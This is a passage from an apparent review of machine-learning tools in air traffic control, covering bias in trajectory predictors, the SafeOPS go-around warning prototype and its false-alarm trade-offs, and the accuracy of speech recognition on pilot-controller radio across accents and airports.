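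A heavy aircraft near its maximum altitude may climb slowly without being instructed to, and the filter removes these returns too. Step 5 of the method then prevents the model from ever generating such a climb, which could hide a conflict with traffic that the slow aircraft fails to get above in time.

The filter also keeps interventions that do not produce a level segment, such as a controller's instruction to climb at a certain rate or to reach a level by a certain point. Pepper, Thomas and Xuereb Conti (2026) note in *Fast Surrogate Models for Adaptive Aircraft Trajectory Prediction in En route Airspace* that the latter often shape descents. In the data, the effects of these instructions look like a property of the aircraft.

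Discarding every flight that a controller interrupted would be simpler, but it would leave mostly flights from quiet periods. The remaining flights might also over-represent aircraft that climb quickly, because controllers have less need to interrupt an aircraft that will be well above the traffic. In that case, the model would overestimate how quickly other aircraft climb.

Both approaches depend on finding the interventions, but the records often omit them. For example, a controller may tell a crew by radio to fly directly to a later point on the route without changing the flight plan. Lauderdale's *Using Historical Data to Automatically Identify Air-Traffic Control Behavior* describes a NASA project to infer these interventions. The method would learn the usual errors of existing predictors, then look for deviations from the prediction that suggest an unrecorded instruction. It would probably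 confuse some interventions with the effects of unusual weather or pilots' own choices.

### Telling the predictor what the controller has ordered

The other remedy is to give the predictor the current clearance and have it predict what the aircraft will do if that clearance doesn't change. The model of Hodgkin and colleagues is well suited to this because BADA can stop a climb at whatever level the controller has set. In their tests, however, the inputs included the highest level reached in each recorded climb segment, so the model already had information about where the climb would end. This was the most important input for thrust. In live use, the cleared level would have to replace it, and that level would be correct only until the controller changed it.

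*Graph-based Complexity Forecasts in UK En Route Airspace Using Relevant Aircraft Interactions* (2026) starts each prediction from the controller's last instruction. To decide which aircraft a controller has to consider together, it takes a range of two standard deviations either side of the predicted altitude and adds a buffer of 1,000 feet. With the 500-foot error from the earlier example, the range would extend 2,000 feet above and below the prediction, so the planned gap of 1,500 feet would not rule out an interaction.

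This caution produces more alerts. A controller who plans to stop a climb in two minutes will get a warning about a conflict that was never going to happen. If this occurs at the same crossing every few minutes, the controller may start to ignore the warnings there. That is a good reason to limit false alerts as well as missed ones, as ERAM's requirements did.

A predictor conditioned on clearances also needs them to be complete and timely, both in the training data and in use. *Integrating spoken instructions into flight trajectory prediction to optimize automation* (2023) feeds controllers' spoken instructions into the predictor, because past positions reflect a new instruction only after the aircraft has begun to respond. The prediction can also help catch a pilot's misunderstanding of an instruction, because the aircraft then departs from the predicted path. But a transcription error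 could make the tool predict the wrong flight level.

Developers can also model aircraft behaviour and controller behaviour separately. Bastas and Vouros (2022), in *Data-driven prediction of Air Traffic Controllers reactions to resolving conflicts*, train a model to predict when and how a controller will react to a conflict. A provider could combine such a model with an aircraft model to forecast demand, and use the aircraft model alone to detect conflicts. This would work only if the aircraft model had not already learned the controllers' habits.

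These studies describe several ways to limit the bias, but none measures how many conflicts would go undetected because of it if a learned predictor were used.

### New airlines, fleets and routes

The airline is such a useful input because airlines give their crews different instructions. One may prefer a fast climb and another a slower, cheaper one. Hodgkin and colleagues group infrequent airlines under a single label, "other". The model would predict a new airline's flights from the typical behaviour of this mixed group, even if the airline flew quite differently. As with COAST, an established airline that changed its instructions would keep its label, so the predictions for its flights would be out of date.

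Routes cause a similar problem because the model uses them to estimate weight. It classes each flight as within the UK, to the rest of Europe or long-haul. A 737 bound for Amsterdam and one bound for the Canary Islands both count as European, although the second carries much more fuel and climbs more slowly. The UK exit point helps distinguish them on familiar routes. If an airline moves its aircraft from short routes to long ones, the airline, aircraft type and route category may all stay the same while the climbs become slower.

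Live radar data can correct some of these errors. Pepper and colleagues fit many possible climb models to past flights, then give more weight to those that match the new radar returns arriving every six seconds. After some returns from a heavy aircraft, the models of slow climbs have the most weight. In tests, this improved on the best alternative by 46.3% in estimating the time to the top of the climb and by 64.7% in estimating the time to the bottom of the descent. The method needs data from part of the climb before it can correct the rest, so it helps least just after take-off. Radar data also cannot show that a controller is about to stop the climb.

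## Warning tower controllers of go-arounds: the SafeOPS project

Crews go around, climbing away for another approach, when, for example, they are flying too fast to land or the runway is not clear. *Guidelines on Decision Intelligence in Air Traffic Management* (Beller, Humm and colleagues, 2022) reports that this happens on about 3 in 1,000 approaches across Europe. Crews and controllers train for go-arounds, which cause few problems in light traffic.

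A go-around is more dangerous on a busy runway that handles both landings and take-offs. There, the tower controller, who clears aircraft to land and take off, fits one departure into each gap between landings. If the second landing aircraft goes around just as the departure lifts off, both climb out in the same direction, one close behind the other. At Munich, the standard go-around route and one of the departure routes both begin straight ahead and then turn left. In cloud, the controller cannot see the aircraft from the tower, and pilots report a go-around only after they have the aircraft under control and on course.

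Beller, Özer and colleagues simulated this case in *Evaluating the Operational Impact of Tactics Enabled by an AI-Based Decision Support* (2023). The two aircraft came within 1.93 nautical miles of each other while less than 300 metres apart vertically. The separation minimum there is 3 nautical miles horizontally or 300 metres vertically. With an earlier warning, the controller could have kept the departure on the ground.

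### The data and the model

SafeOPS was a European research project that built a prototype to warn tower controllers of go-arounds. The Technical University of Munich coordinated it, and SESAR JU lists the German provider DFS and the airlines Iberia and Pegasus among the project's partners. *SafeOPS Final Project Results Report* (Beller, Abate and colleagues, 2023) describes 646 days of aircraft position broadcasts and routine weather reports from two airports. The data include 227,044 approaches with 646 go-arounds at Munich Airport, and 377,712 approaches with 1,237 go-arounds at a second hub.

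The developers calculated more than 200 inputs for each approach, covering the flight, the weather, how the aircraft was flying and how the airport had performed over the previous hour. The model estimates the probability of a go-around when the aircraft is 6, 4 and 2 nautical miles from the runway. If the estimate exceeds a threshold, the aircraft's symbol changes colour on the radar display.

An algorithm labelled each recorded approach as a landing or a go-around. The developers inspected a sample of the go-arounds by eye and compared monthly totals with a provider's count, which are sensible checks against systematic mislabelling. But the label does not give the reason for a go-around, and Beller and colleagues do not describe separating go-arounds by cause. Some crews went around because a controller told them to. A model trained on those cases partly predicts controllers' instructions,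 much as a trajectory predictor can learn the level-offs that controllers instruct.

The table gives the results for Munich. Precision is the share of warnings that were correct, and recall is the share of go-arounds that the tool predicted. The times are based on an approach speed of 135 knots and a go-around that begins 0.9 nautical miles from the runway, as in the simulation.

| Distance from runway | Time before go-around | Precision | Recall | Correct warnings |
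|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 nautical miles | 136 seconds | 91% | 8% | 10 of 11 |
| 4 nautical miles | 83 seconds | 87% | 21% | 27 of 31 |
| 2 nautical miles | 29 seconds | 88% | 34% | 44 of 50 |

The whole numbers in the last column are reconstructed from the published percentages, which they fit exactly if the test set contained 129 go-arounds, a fifth of Munich's 646. If so, the 91% precision at 6 nautical miles is based on only 11 warnings, and its 95% confidence interval runs from about 59% to nearly 100%. Go-arounds are so rare that even two years of traffic at a major airport provide little data about them.

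### Why most warnings can be false

Suppose that 30 of 10,000 approaches end in a go-around, and that a tool catches 60% of them and wrongly flags 1% of normal landings. It gives 18 true warnings, and 1% of 9,970 landings is about 100 false ones. The probability that a warning is right is therefore

$$\Pr(\text{go-around}\mid\text{warning}) = \frac{0.6\times 30}{0.6\times 30 + 0.01\times 9{,}970} \approx 0.15$$

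About six in seven of the tool's warnings are false, although it wrongly flags only one normal landing in a hundred. Normal landings are so much more common than go-arounds that even this small share of them outnumbers the go-arounds.

Accuracy, the share of all approaches that the tool classifies correctly, does not show this. The tool makes 112 errors (12 missed go-arounds and 100 false warnings), so its accuracy is 98.9%. Choosing a tool by accuracy would favour one that never gives a warning, which makes only 30 errors and scores 99.7%.

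Some real results are worse than the example. *Predicting airplane go arounds* (Figuet, 2020) reports a model that caught half of all go-arounds with a false positive rate below 7%. At 7% and the example's go-around rate, the model would give 15 true warnings and about 700 false ones, so only 2% of its warnings would be right. SafeOPS had a far lower false positive rate of about 0.009%, with 4 false warnings at 4 nautical miles in some 45,000 landings, but achieving this meant missing four go-arounds in five.

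Precision also changes with the weather. If the tool in the example keeps the same two error rates, 6% of its warnings are correct on a calm day with 1 go-around per 1,000 approaches, and 55% are correct on a gusty day with 20 per 1,000. Average precision over two years can therefore mislead a controller on both days, just as an average over all landings in COAST can hide errors on rare aircraft types.

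### What controllers did with a warning

The researchers ran simulations with five controllers in the summer of 2022 to find out how controllers would use the tool. Each controller watched an imitation radar display and gave instructions to an operator, who steered the simulated aircraft. The researchers scripted the warnings in advance instead of running the model.

| Warning at | If the warning is right | If the warning is false |
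|---|---|---|
| 6 nautical miles | The controller holds the departure off the runway. The aircraft stay more than 1,000 metres apart in height, but the departure loses its gap. | The arriving aircraft lands, and the departure has lost its gap for nothing. |
| 4 nautical miles | The departure is already on the runway, so the controller keeps it there and orders the arriving aircraft to go around. They stay more than 1,000 metres apart in height. | The controller orders a go-around for an aircraft that would have landed. |
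| 2 nautical miles | Nothing changes, because the departure already has its take-off clearance. | Nothing changes. |

The tool detects the most go-arounds when the arriving aircraft is 2 nautical miles away. But the controllers gave take-off clearance when it was about 2.7 nautical miles away, so a warning at 2 nautical miles came roughly 19 seconds too late. Controllers in the project's workshops still expected such a warning to improve their awareness of the situation, but it did not affect any measured outcome.

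The response at 4 nautical miles also complicates monitoring. Because the controller orders a go-around after a false warning, the flight records look the same as after a correct one. A provider that checked the live tool against recorded go-arounds would count the false warning as a success, and a model retrained on those records would learn to repeat it. To avoid this, the provider would have to record every instruction that followed a warning and exclude those cases from the count. Shadow running would give a cleaner estimate of precision, since nobody would act on the warnings.

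The simulation used one fixed weight for each of the two aircraft, one approach speed and one pair of routes, so its distances apply only to that case. A follow-up paper, *Subset Simulation Based Operational Risk Assessment of Procedures for Go-Around Handling* (Beller, Özer and colleagues, 2024), assesses the risk of lost separation and traffic alarms under the new procedures. Subset simulation estimates the probability of a rare event through a series of less rare ones that lead to it. If each of four stages has a probability of 1 in 10 given the one before, the final event has a probability of 1 in 10,000, and a few thousand runs may be enough to estimate it. A program carries out the controllers' tactics in their place, so the procedures can be tested in many more conditions, but the method can't test whether people would follow them.

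### Setting the threshold by the controller's next action

A lower threshold catches more go-arounds and produces more false warnings. Where to set it depends on what the controller does next. Let $p$ be the probability of a go-around, $B$ the harm that a correct warning prevents, and $C$ the cost of acting on a false one. A warning is worth giving if

$$pB > (1-p)\,C \quad\Longleftrightarrow\quad p > \frac{C}{B+C}$$

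If the controller only gives the arriving crew an alternative route to fly in case of a go-around, a false warning takes up a few seconds of radio time. A go-around probability of 2% would justify the warning if the benefit of a correct warning were 50 times the harm of a false one. If the controller orders the aircraft to go around, a false warning leads to a second approach and causes the manoeuvre that the tool is meant to make safer. The threshold would be 33% if the benefit were only twice the harm. These ratios are invented, but they show that one model may need different thresholds at different distances. The estimate of harm should also include the effect on later warnings, since controllers who have seen many false warnings may ignore a true one.

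The SafeOPS developers instead set their threshold to suit controllers, who wanted definite information in busy traffic and were unsure how to react to a probability. They aimed for about 90% precision and accepted a recall of about 20%, so that controllers could treat a warning as almost certain. This fits how controllers work, but the developers did not weigh the harm of a lost landing slot against that of a lost separation. Beller and colleagues acknowledge that the project made no cost–benefit assessment, which they expect would give a minimum acceptable precision.

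Some controllers questioned whether they needed predictions at all. They would have been happy with a fast, reliable alert that an aircraft had already begun to go around, because it would save the seconds before the pilot reports it. Beller and colleagues concede that such a detector would be easier to introduce, for both economic and regulatory reasons. It would alert controllers too late to keep a departure on the ground, but it should give far fewer false warnings because it would not have to predict what a crew will do. A fair test of the SafeOPS tool would compare it with this detector as well as with today's practice.

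### When the tool gives no warning

The project's risk analysis used EUROCONTROL's Accident Incident Model, which traces how failures of successive safety barriers can lead to a collision. Analysts identified which of the controller's tasks the tool would affect, including managing the runway and keeping aircraft separated. They concluded that earlier warnings would give controllers more time and spread their work more evenly. They also found two hazards, both of which they considered highly unlikely. Controllers might become too confident that an aircraft will land or go around, and cancelling a take-off clearance could lead to an aircraft running off the runway.

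That judgement needs more support, because the analysis did not include data on the model's performance or reliability. The simulation does not provide that support either, because the researchers left out missed warnings. They assumed that controllers would handle these cases as they handle go-arounds today. That assumption would be false if controllers relied too much on the tool, and Beller and colleagues see a need to train controllers not to treat the absence of a warning as a prediction that the aircraft will land.

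In the Munich figures, the chance of a go-around is about 1 in 352 before the aircraft reaches 4 nautical miles, and it falls only to about 1 in 445 if the tool then gives no warning. The absence of a warning therefore gives a controller little reason to clear a departure more readily.

Even a small change in controllers' behaviour could cancel the tool's benefit. At 4 nautical miles, the tool missed 102 go-arounds and caught 27, or nearly four missed for each one caught. If controllers become less ready for go-arounds when they get no warning, each missed case could do more harm than it would have without the tool. The tool makes the tower less safe overall if that extra harm is more than about a quarter of the harm each correct warning prevents.

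### Reliance, skill and workload

SafeOPS provides little direct evidence about over-reliance, because the simulation did not examine human factors. However, its workshops found, as did two related projects, TAPAS and ARTIMATION, that controllers under pressure have no time to read an explanation of a prediction. They prefer a simple display and would rather build trust in training and debriefing. A controller who sees a warning 83 seconds before a possible go-around will therefore probably accept or ignore it without checking. Whether that is safe depends on the tool's precision in those conditions and on how well the controller's trust matches that precision.

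The concern that automation erodes skill is older than machine learning. In *Ironies of automation*, Bainbridge argued that automation takes over routine work and leaves people with the difficult cases, for which they then get less practice. *Development of a Holistic Assessment Framework for the Design of AI-Based Automation* (Stroeve, Kirwan and Everdij, 2026) cites this paper alongside Endsley's more recent argument that people find it harder to judge the limits of an AI system as it becomes more capable. Both are general arguments, not measurements of controllers at work. For SafeOPS, they suggest that a better tool could create a greater risk. While the tool misses four go-arounds in five, controllers still get regular practice at handling them without a warning. If it caught nine in ten, they would rarely face one without a warning, and training would have to replace that experience.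 Amsterdam's airport already relies on such training because its runways are so interdependent. The Dutch provider LVNL teaches tower controllers there about the possible consequences of a go-around, according to the Flight Safety Foundation.

The simulation measured workload by counting the controller's instructions and coordination calls. A go-around without a warning took six, three of them with both aircraft already in the air. A correct warning at 4 nautical miles reduced the total to four, one of them with both aircraft in the air. A false warning at the same distance raised the count for a normal landing from three to four. A go-around that the tool failed to predict would presumably still take six, but a controller who had come to expect a warning might start on them later.

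### Assessing the controller and the tool together

Stroeve and Everdij of NLR, the Royal Netherlands Aerospace Centre, address this interaction in a framework they developed with Kirwan. They argue that the safety of an AI component depends on how it interacts with people, procedures, other systems and the traffic. Human assessors in Project Bluebird examine an AI controller alone, which does not establish whether it would be safe as part of that larger system.

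The framework covers ten areas: safety, resilience, security, human factors, accountability, responsibility, liability, efficiency, societal sustainability and environmental sustainability. Assessors examine critical scenarios and rate each area as acceptable, tolerable or unacceptable. They then consider the combined result, including uncertainty and trade-offs between areas. The seven-step cycle ends either in a change to the design or in a more detailed version for the next stage of development. At each stage, assessors consider both human and technical readiness, so a model that works well does not advance if its users are not ready.

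Stroeve and colleagues illustrate the method with the Intelligent Sequence Assistant, a research prototype that helps controllers decide the order of aircraft. A conventional test might measure how often the suggested order is efficient. Their method also requires considering what happens when, for example, a controller follows a poor suggestion, or rejects a good one and has to rebuild the sequence in heavy traffic. They call the example a first step towards empirical validation and describe its findings as qualitative, since no comparable system is in live use.

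Applying the framework to SafeOPS would make the gaps in its assessment easy to see. The project has simulation results for safety, resilience and capacity, but it carried out no security assessment and only an initial study of human performance. Assessors would still have to agree on how many lost landing slots are worth one prevented conflict before they could call the loss tolerable, because the ratings would not determine that.

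### Early warnings against frequent false ones

Beller and colleagues estimate that about 30 go-arounds in 300,000 approaches occur in the conditions where the tool matters, which are poor visibility, dense traffic and conflicting routes. The tool would improve safety and resilience in about 10 of these cases and reduce capacity in about 4. They leave the question of whether the lost capacity is acceptable to a future cost assessment. They expect the tool to become more valuable as traffic increases, because tight gaps between aircraft will become more common.

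The estimate of 10 may be optimistic. Munich's recall at 4 nautical miles would give about 6 in 30. Its recall at 2 nautical miles would give about 10, but warnings at that distance changed nothing in the simulations, so the tool would have to do better at the other airport than at Munich to prevent 10. Preventing six close encounters could still be worth losing a few slots, provided that controllers remain as ready as before for the other 24.

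Frequent false warnings are a strong argument against a tool like the one in the base-rate example. It would interrupt the controller about once every 85 approaches, usually with a false warning, and at 4 nautical miles the usual response would be to order a go-around for an aircraft that would have landed normally. SafeOPS avoids this by giving very few warnings, so the main risk is instead that controllers will be too confident when no warning appears. A warning at 4 nautical miles is therefore worth testing further, but the present evidence does not justify using one in a tower.

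Such a test is hard to make realistic. At Munich's rates, a simulator with 30 landings an hour would produce a warning at 4 nautical miles about once in 49 hours, and a false one about once in 380 hours. Researchers have to make go-arounds far more common to finish in a reasonable time, but controllers who expect one every few minutes will be more alert than on an ordinary shift. Researchers could limit this effect by including a few unannounced go-arounds in long sessions of routine traffic, then compare how quickly controllers react with and without the tool.

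## Transcribing radio speech between pilots and controllers

Pilots and controllers still exchange most instructions by voice radio, so software such as a trajectory predictor can use a clearance only after the controller has typed or clicked it in. According to CORDIS's *Better automatic speech recognition for safer air traffic control*, this work takes up to a third of controllers' time.

Speech recognition turns the recording into words. Speech understanding then turns the words into a call sign (the name that identifies a flight on the radio), a type of command and a value. "Speedbird two thousand, reduce one eighty" becomes flight BAW2000, reduce speed, 180 knots. The pilot repeats the instruction, and the controller listens to this readback to catch misunderstandings. A tool can also compare the readback with the instruction.

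The table lists the main uses, roughly from the least harmful errors to the most.

| Use | Effect of an error |
|---|---|
| Searching old recordings | An investigator misses a call |
| Simulating pilots in controller training | The simulated aircraft does the wrong thing |
| Showing radio calls to pilots as text | A wrong altitude on the screen may confirm what the pilot misheard |
| Alerting controllers to wrong readbacks | A missed error goes uncorrected if the controller also misses it |
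| Filling in flight labels, the text beside each aircraft on the radar display | A wrong cleared level misleads the controller and any conflict detector that uses it |

The order of the last two is debatable. A wrong label adds a new error, whereas a readback error that the tool misses would have occurred anyway. But if controllers listen less carefully because they expect an alert, the missed error can be just as dangerous.

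Midwest ATC, which runs more than 100 control facilities, plans to start with a safer use, producing searchable transcripts for investigations, quality reviews and training, according to AVweb's *Contract Towers to Adopt AI Technology*. The US research organisation MITRE likewise built a prototype for the FAA that analyses recorded conversations, according to FedScoop's *MITRE researched air traffic language AI tool for FAA, documents show*. Rohde & Schwarz's CERTIUM AI, shown at a trade fair in 2026, goes further by updating flight information and checking for readback errors in real time. ETN's *Tekoäly alkaa tulkita lentäjän ja lennonjohdon välistä radioliikennettä* reports the vendor's claims but gives no error rates.

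### Recordings from few places and few voices

Radio speech is fast, noisy and full of local names. Icelandic controllers send aircraft to points called Gunpa and Robur, names that would not be in the data used to train a recogniser in Prague. Accents vary too, and the public recordings cover few of them. *Adapting Automatic Speech Recognition for Accented Air Traffic Control Communications* (Wee, Wong and colleagues, 2025) lists 17 collections, most with European or North American accents and none with Southeast Asian ones.

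Two of these collections appear in most studies. ATCOSIM contains about ten hours of speech by ten non-native English speakers, recorded with headsets in a simulator, so it has no radio noise. ATCO2 has more than 5,000 hours of real radio traffic, but most of its transcripts were produced by speech-recognition software, so a model trained on them also learns that software's mistakes. A third collection, *ATCSpeech* (2019), has 58.5 hours in Mandarin and English. About 54 of those hours come from control towers, and women speak in far fewer recordings than men.

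Cleaning the data can make them even less representative. In *ATCCaps*, Li, Song and colleagues (2026) kept only training clips that had a clear signal, lasted at least a second and contained a recognised call sign. This left about 200 of 5,000 hours, or 4%. They checked the call signs in a machine transcript against a list of nearby aircraft, so a clip would usually fail if the speech recogniser had garbled its call sign. The remaining clips therefore probably over-represent speakers whom that recogniser already understood. Li and colleagues inspected 100 rejected clips and judged 96 of the rejections reasonable. This shows that the filter follows its rules, but controllers also have to deal with the noisy calls it removes.

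### Early benchmarks and the 2022 study

Researchers usually compare recognisers by word error rate:

$$\text{WER} = \frac{S + D + I}{N}$$

Here $S$ is the number of wrong words, $D$ the number of missing words, $I$ the number of extra words and $N$ the number of words spoken. Because extra words count as errors, the rate can exceed 100%.

In *Automatic Speech Recognition Benchmark for Air-Traffic Communications*, Zuluaga-Gomez, Motlicek and colleagues (2020) trained models on more than 170 hours of speech and reported an average word error rate of 7.75% across four collections. They concluded that the amount of data had minimised the differences between accents.

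A later study by some of the same researchers gives reason to doubt this. In *How Does Pre-trained Wav2Vec 2.0 Perform on Domain Shifted ASR?*, Zuluaga-Gomez, Prasad and colleagues (2022) took wav2vec 2.0, a neural network already trained on large amounts of ordinary speech, and tuned it on 11 hours from one collection. They then tested it on other collections, with test sets of 1.1 to 2.6 hours.

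| Tuned on | US test | Czech test | ATCO2 test | ATCOSIM, men | ATCOSIM, women |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US recordings | 25.0% | 64.1% | 58.7% | 41.1% | 35.7% |
| Czech recordings | 54.6% | 21.9% | 47.9% | 32.5% | 24.6% |

The error rate more than doubled on another country's radio traffic. The collections differ in accent, place names and noise, so the table does not show which difference mattered most.

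Adding tuning data from other places reduced errors on unfamiliar traffic but increased them on London approach traffic. When the researchers increased the tuning data from 32 hours, all from London and Iceland, to 132 hours from many sources, the error rate fell from 34.6% to 23.3% on ATCO2 but rose from 6.8% to 9.3% on London approach. A provider that tunes a model for its own airport may therefore get a lower average error rate with a narrower dataset, but with more errors for speakers who are rare there.

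Error also rose with noise. An older type of model had a word error rate of 7.7% on London recordings, where speech was at least 20 decibels stronger than the noise, and 35.8% on recordings where it was 5 to 15 decibels stronger. But the model's training data included other London recordings, so noise explains only part of the increase in error.

To compare men and women, the researchers trained and tested separate models on each group's ATCOSIM speech. With 3.5 hours of training speech, the error rate was 28.7% for men and 12.4% for women. The women spoke faster, so slower speech does not explain their lower error rate. However, there were only ten speakers, so one or two men who were hard to understand could have produced much of the gap. The result is a reason to test each group, but it is weak evidence about men and women in general.

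### Results from 2025 and 2026

Wee and colleagues, who work for Singapore's air force, tuned Whisper, OpenAI's general speech recogniser, on 37 hours of Southeast Asian radio speech. They compared the tuned model with a Whisper model of the same size that another project had tuned on the ATCO2 dataset.

| Whisper Small | ATCO2 | ATCOSIM | Southeast Asian speech |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not tuned | 96.4% | 91.1% | 122.6% |
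| Tuned on ATCO2 | 42.5% | 54.3% | 70.4% |
| Tuned on Southeast Asian speech | 57.4% | 51.1% | 9.8% |

The new model works well on the home recordings but gets about half the words wrong on recordings from elsewhere. Accent may be one reason, but phraseology, place names and recording conditions also differed. The study split the home recordings 70/15/15 into training, test and validation sets, but does not report whether it kept each speaker to one set. If the same controllers appear in the training and test sets, the 9.8% error rate is too optimistic for controllers whose speech was not in the training set.

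Word error rates from different studies are hard to compare. On ATCO2, Van Doorn's *Applying Large-Scale Weakly Supervised Automatic Speech Recognition to Air Traffic Control* reports 13.5% for a tuned Whisper, while Wee and colleagues measured 37.6% for the best tuned version they tried. Differences in formatting may explain some of this. If one transcript has "180" and the other "one eight zero", a simple comparison counts several errors even though the meaning is the same. *Language Conditioning Improves Accuracy of Aircraft Goal Prediction in Non-Towered Airspace* (2025) makes the same general point.

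Results from 2026 confirm that some local data helps a great deal. In *Synthetic Audio Generation Framework for Air Traffic Control Speech Recognition* (2026), tuning Whisper Small on 1 hour 12 minutes of real ATCO2 speech cut its word error rate from 63.3% to 22.7%. Tuning only on artificial speech, with converted voices and accents, lowered it to 28.1% at best. In *ASTRA*, Chew, Wu and colleagues (2026) used mostly artificial speech to train the recogniser for a Singaporean training simulator. Their recogniser had an error rate of 23% on local speech, compared with up to 108% for untuned recognisers. That error rate may be tolerable in a simulator, where a misunderstood instruction endangers nobody.

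Li and colleagues tested whether a model could tell if a given call sign occurs in a clip. It was right 89% of the time on recordings from their own source and 77% on Czech ones, where guessing would score about 50%. Of the 366 call signs in their main test set, 133 were absent from training. Li and colleagues do not report accuracy separately for these 133, although a new airline's flights would also have call signs absent from training.

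### Call signs and commands

A low word error rate can hide errors in the words that matter. If 95% of words are right and errors are independent, a five-word call sign is entirely right only

$$0.95^5 \approx 77\%$$

of the time. In a 2018 competition, the best team had a word error rate of 7.6% but scored only 82% on call signs, measured by F1, according to Pellegrini, Farinas and colleagues (2018), in *The Airbus Air Traffic Control speech recognition 2018 challenge*. Pilots' speech was also twice as hard to transcribe as controllers'.

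Word error rate can also make a system look worse than it is, because software can check an uncertain call sign against the aircraft on radar and choose the best match. Helmke, Ondřej and colleagues did this in HAAWAII, a European project with recordings from London approach control and Icelandic en-route control, and describe it in *Readback Error Detection by Automatic Speech Recognition and Understanding*. The table gives the results of their rule-based method.

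| Speakers | Word error rate | Call sign right | Whole command right | Command wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| London controllers | 2.8% | 97.5% | 93.2% | 3.6% |
| London pilots | 7.1% | 95.9% | 79.9% | 11.5% |
| Icelandic controllers | 2.9% | 96.9% | 92.3% | 4.3% |
| Icelandic pilots | 10.4% | 88.4% | 71.3% | 9.7% |

If word errors were independent, a word error rate of 7.1% would mean that the system got 69% of the London pilots' five-word call signs right. It actually got 95.9% of their call signs right because it used information about which aircraft were nearby. In Iceland, the researchers had no flight plans, and about 10% of the call signs that controllers addressed were missing from the radar data.

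Word error rate also ranks the two groups of pilots in the wrong order for some purposes. The recogniser transcribed the London pilots more accurately but extracted wrong commands from their speech more often. When the output is used to fill in labels, a wrong command is usually worse than none, because a controller can see that a field is empty.

Even with perfect transcription, the software would get some commands wrong. When people transcribed the Icelandic pilots' speech, it still got only 88.3% of commands right. Pilots shorten their phrases, and its rules did not cover everything they said.

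### Detecting wrong readbacks

*Lessons Learned in ATCO2* (2023) cites estimates that between 1 in 100 and 1 in 16 communications contain an error. Helmke and colleagues looked for readback errors in 7.7 hours of Icelandic speech, excluding silences, which contained 2,200 exchanges, 87 of them with an error. They used two detectors. One turned both sides of each exchange into commands and used written rules to compare them. The other was a neural network that classified the two transcripts directly.

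| Detector and test | Errors detected | Share of alerts that were false |
|---|---|---|
| Neural network, artificial examples | 98% | 1.6% |
| Neural network, real recordings | 43% | 78% |
| Both detectors, exchanges staged by controllers | 82% | 13% |
| Both detectors, real recordings | 82% | 67% |

The neural network's drop from 98% to 43% is a clear case of data bias. The researchers made artificial errors by replacing one value in a correct readback with a similar one, such as a different altitude. In the real recordings, only 12% of the errors were incorrect readbacks, while 51% were missing readbacks. The network had learned to find a kind of error that was uncommon in practice, and the artificial test set contained the same kind.

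The combined detector has the same base-rate problem as the go-around warnings. In the staged test, it wrongly flagged 6 of 25 correct readbacks (24%). On real recordings, it flagged only about 7% of error-free exchanges, but two-thirds of its alerts were false because real errors are so rare. It gave 145 false alerts, about one for every three minutes of speech.

The rule-based detector alone gave 163 false alerts with automatic transcripts and 113 with human ones, so better transcription would remove less than a third of them. When people also translated the words into commands, only 19 remained. A developer who judged progress by word error rate would therefore miss the larger source of false alerts, which is the translation of words into commands.

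The 82% detection rate also needs some caution. People checked only the exchanges that an automatic search had flagged, so errors that the search missed may not be among the 87 counted. The researchers call 82% very high compared with the 50% to 63% of readback errors that approach and tower controllers detect, but they tested en-route traffic, for which they cite a controller detection rate of 90%. A more useful measure would be the share of errors missed by controllers that the tool catches. Controllers left 22% of the 87 errors uncorrected, but the study does not report the tool's detection rate for these alone.

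Some of the uncorrected errors may have been harmless. A pilot who reads back a wrong frequency will usually find the right one or call again, but a left turn instead of a right one can need immediate action. *Beyond Semantic Accuracy* (2026) grades readback errors by risk and ignores harmless differences in number format. A provider could then demand near-perfect detection of wrong turns and levels and tolerate more misses among other errors.

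Newer detectors use large language models. *SCOPE* (Deng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports 91% accuracy, but on partly artificial dialogues. Accuracy may be lower on real ones, as it was for the HAAWAII network.

### Trials with controllers and the handling of corrections

Speech recognisers are much more accurate for some controllers than for others. *Reducing Controller Workload by Automatic Speech* describes a European trial in which a commercial recogniser got between 31% and 82% of commands right, depending on the controller. The researchers then added a check that predicted which commands were plausible in the current traffic and rejected the others. This reduced the share of wrong commands to between 4.8% and 6.6%.

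The check made wrong entries about equally rare for everyone, but it could not supply the commands that the recogniser had failed to understand. A controller whose commands the recogniser understood 31% of the time would still have to enter most of them by hand. Such a check is also biased against unexpected commands. The MALORCA project, described in *Speech recognition technology for air traffic controllers* (2018), treated any command its arrival planner had not predicted as a recognition error. That is usually right, but the planner may not predict an unusual instruction given in an emergency.

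The six Icelandic controllers in the HAAWAII trial used the phrase "on conversion", which tells the crew to change speed only when they switch from Mach number to indicated airspeed, perhaps 20 minutes later. The software ignored the phrase, so the command appeared to apply at once. The earlier recordings had not revealed this problem, and engineers had to add a rule for the phrase. Controllers from another country might use other phrases that the rules don't cover.

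A readback monitor must also detect when the controller has already corrected the pilot, or it will raise an alert about a resolved problem. Helmke and colleagues added a separate state for this to their rules. For flight labels, the controller corrects the software's entries. If developers later retrain the model on the accepted labels, the training data may include wrong entries that a controller accepted without noticing the error.

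It is still unclear how much error controllers would accept. Zuluaga-Gomez and colleagues require a word error rate below 5%, which the HAAWAII recogniser achieved for controllers' speech but not for pilots'. Helmke and colleagues leave open whether 67% false alerts would rule out their tool, since nobody has decided which errors it should show. They call for simulations in which controllers work with the alerts.

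### Gaps between speakers and safety events

None of these studies shows that a recogniser's poorer performance for some speakers has caused a safety event. They measure transcripts, commands and alerts, mostly on recordings, where the output could not affect traffic. The often-repeated figure that miscommunication contributes to about 80% of aviation incidents refers to people misunderstanding each other, not to recogniser errors. Deng and colleagues attribute the 80% to readback anomalies in their summary but to miscommunication in general in the body of the paper.

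A recogniser could still plausibly cause harm if it often misheard the crews of one foreign airline. Controllers would see repeated false alerts and might start to ignore alerts for that airline's flights, including a correct warning of a wrong flight level. The overall error rate would barely change, as with rare aircraft types in COAST. To find out whether this happens, a provider would have to log each alert in live use, with the speaker's role, the airline and the noise level, and compare what controllers did next.

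## A simulated airspace for testing AI controllers: Project Bluebird

Developers can test a speech recogniser on old recordings, because the software doesn't change what was said, but they need a simulator to test a program that controls aircraft. If the program turns an aircraft left where the human controller turned it right, a recording of the original flight no longer shows what would have happened next. Errors in the simulator then affect the test.

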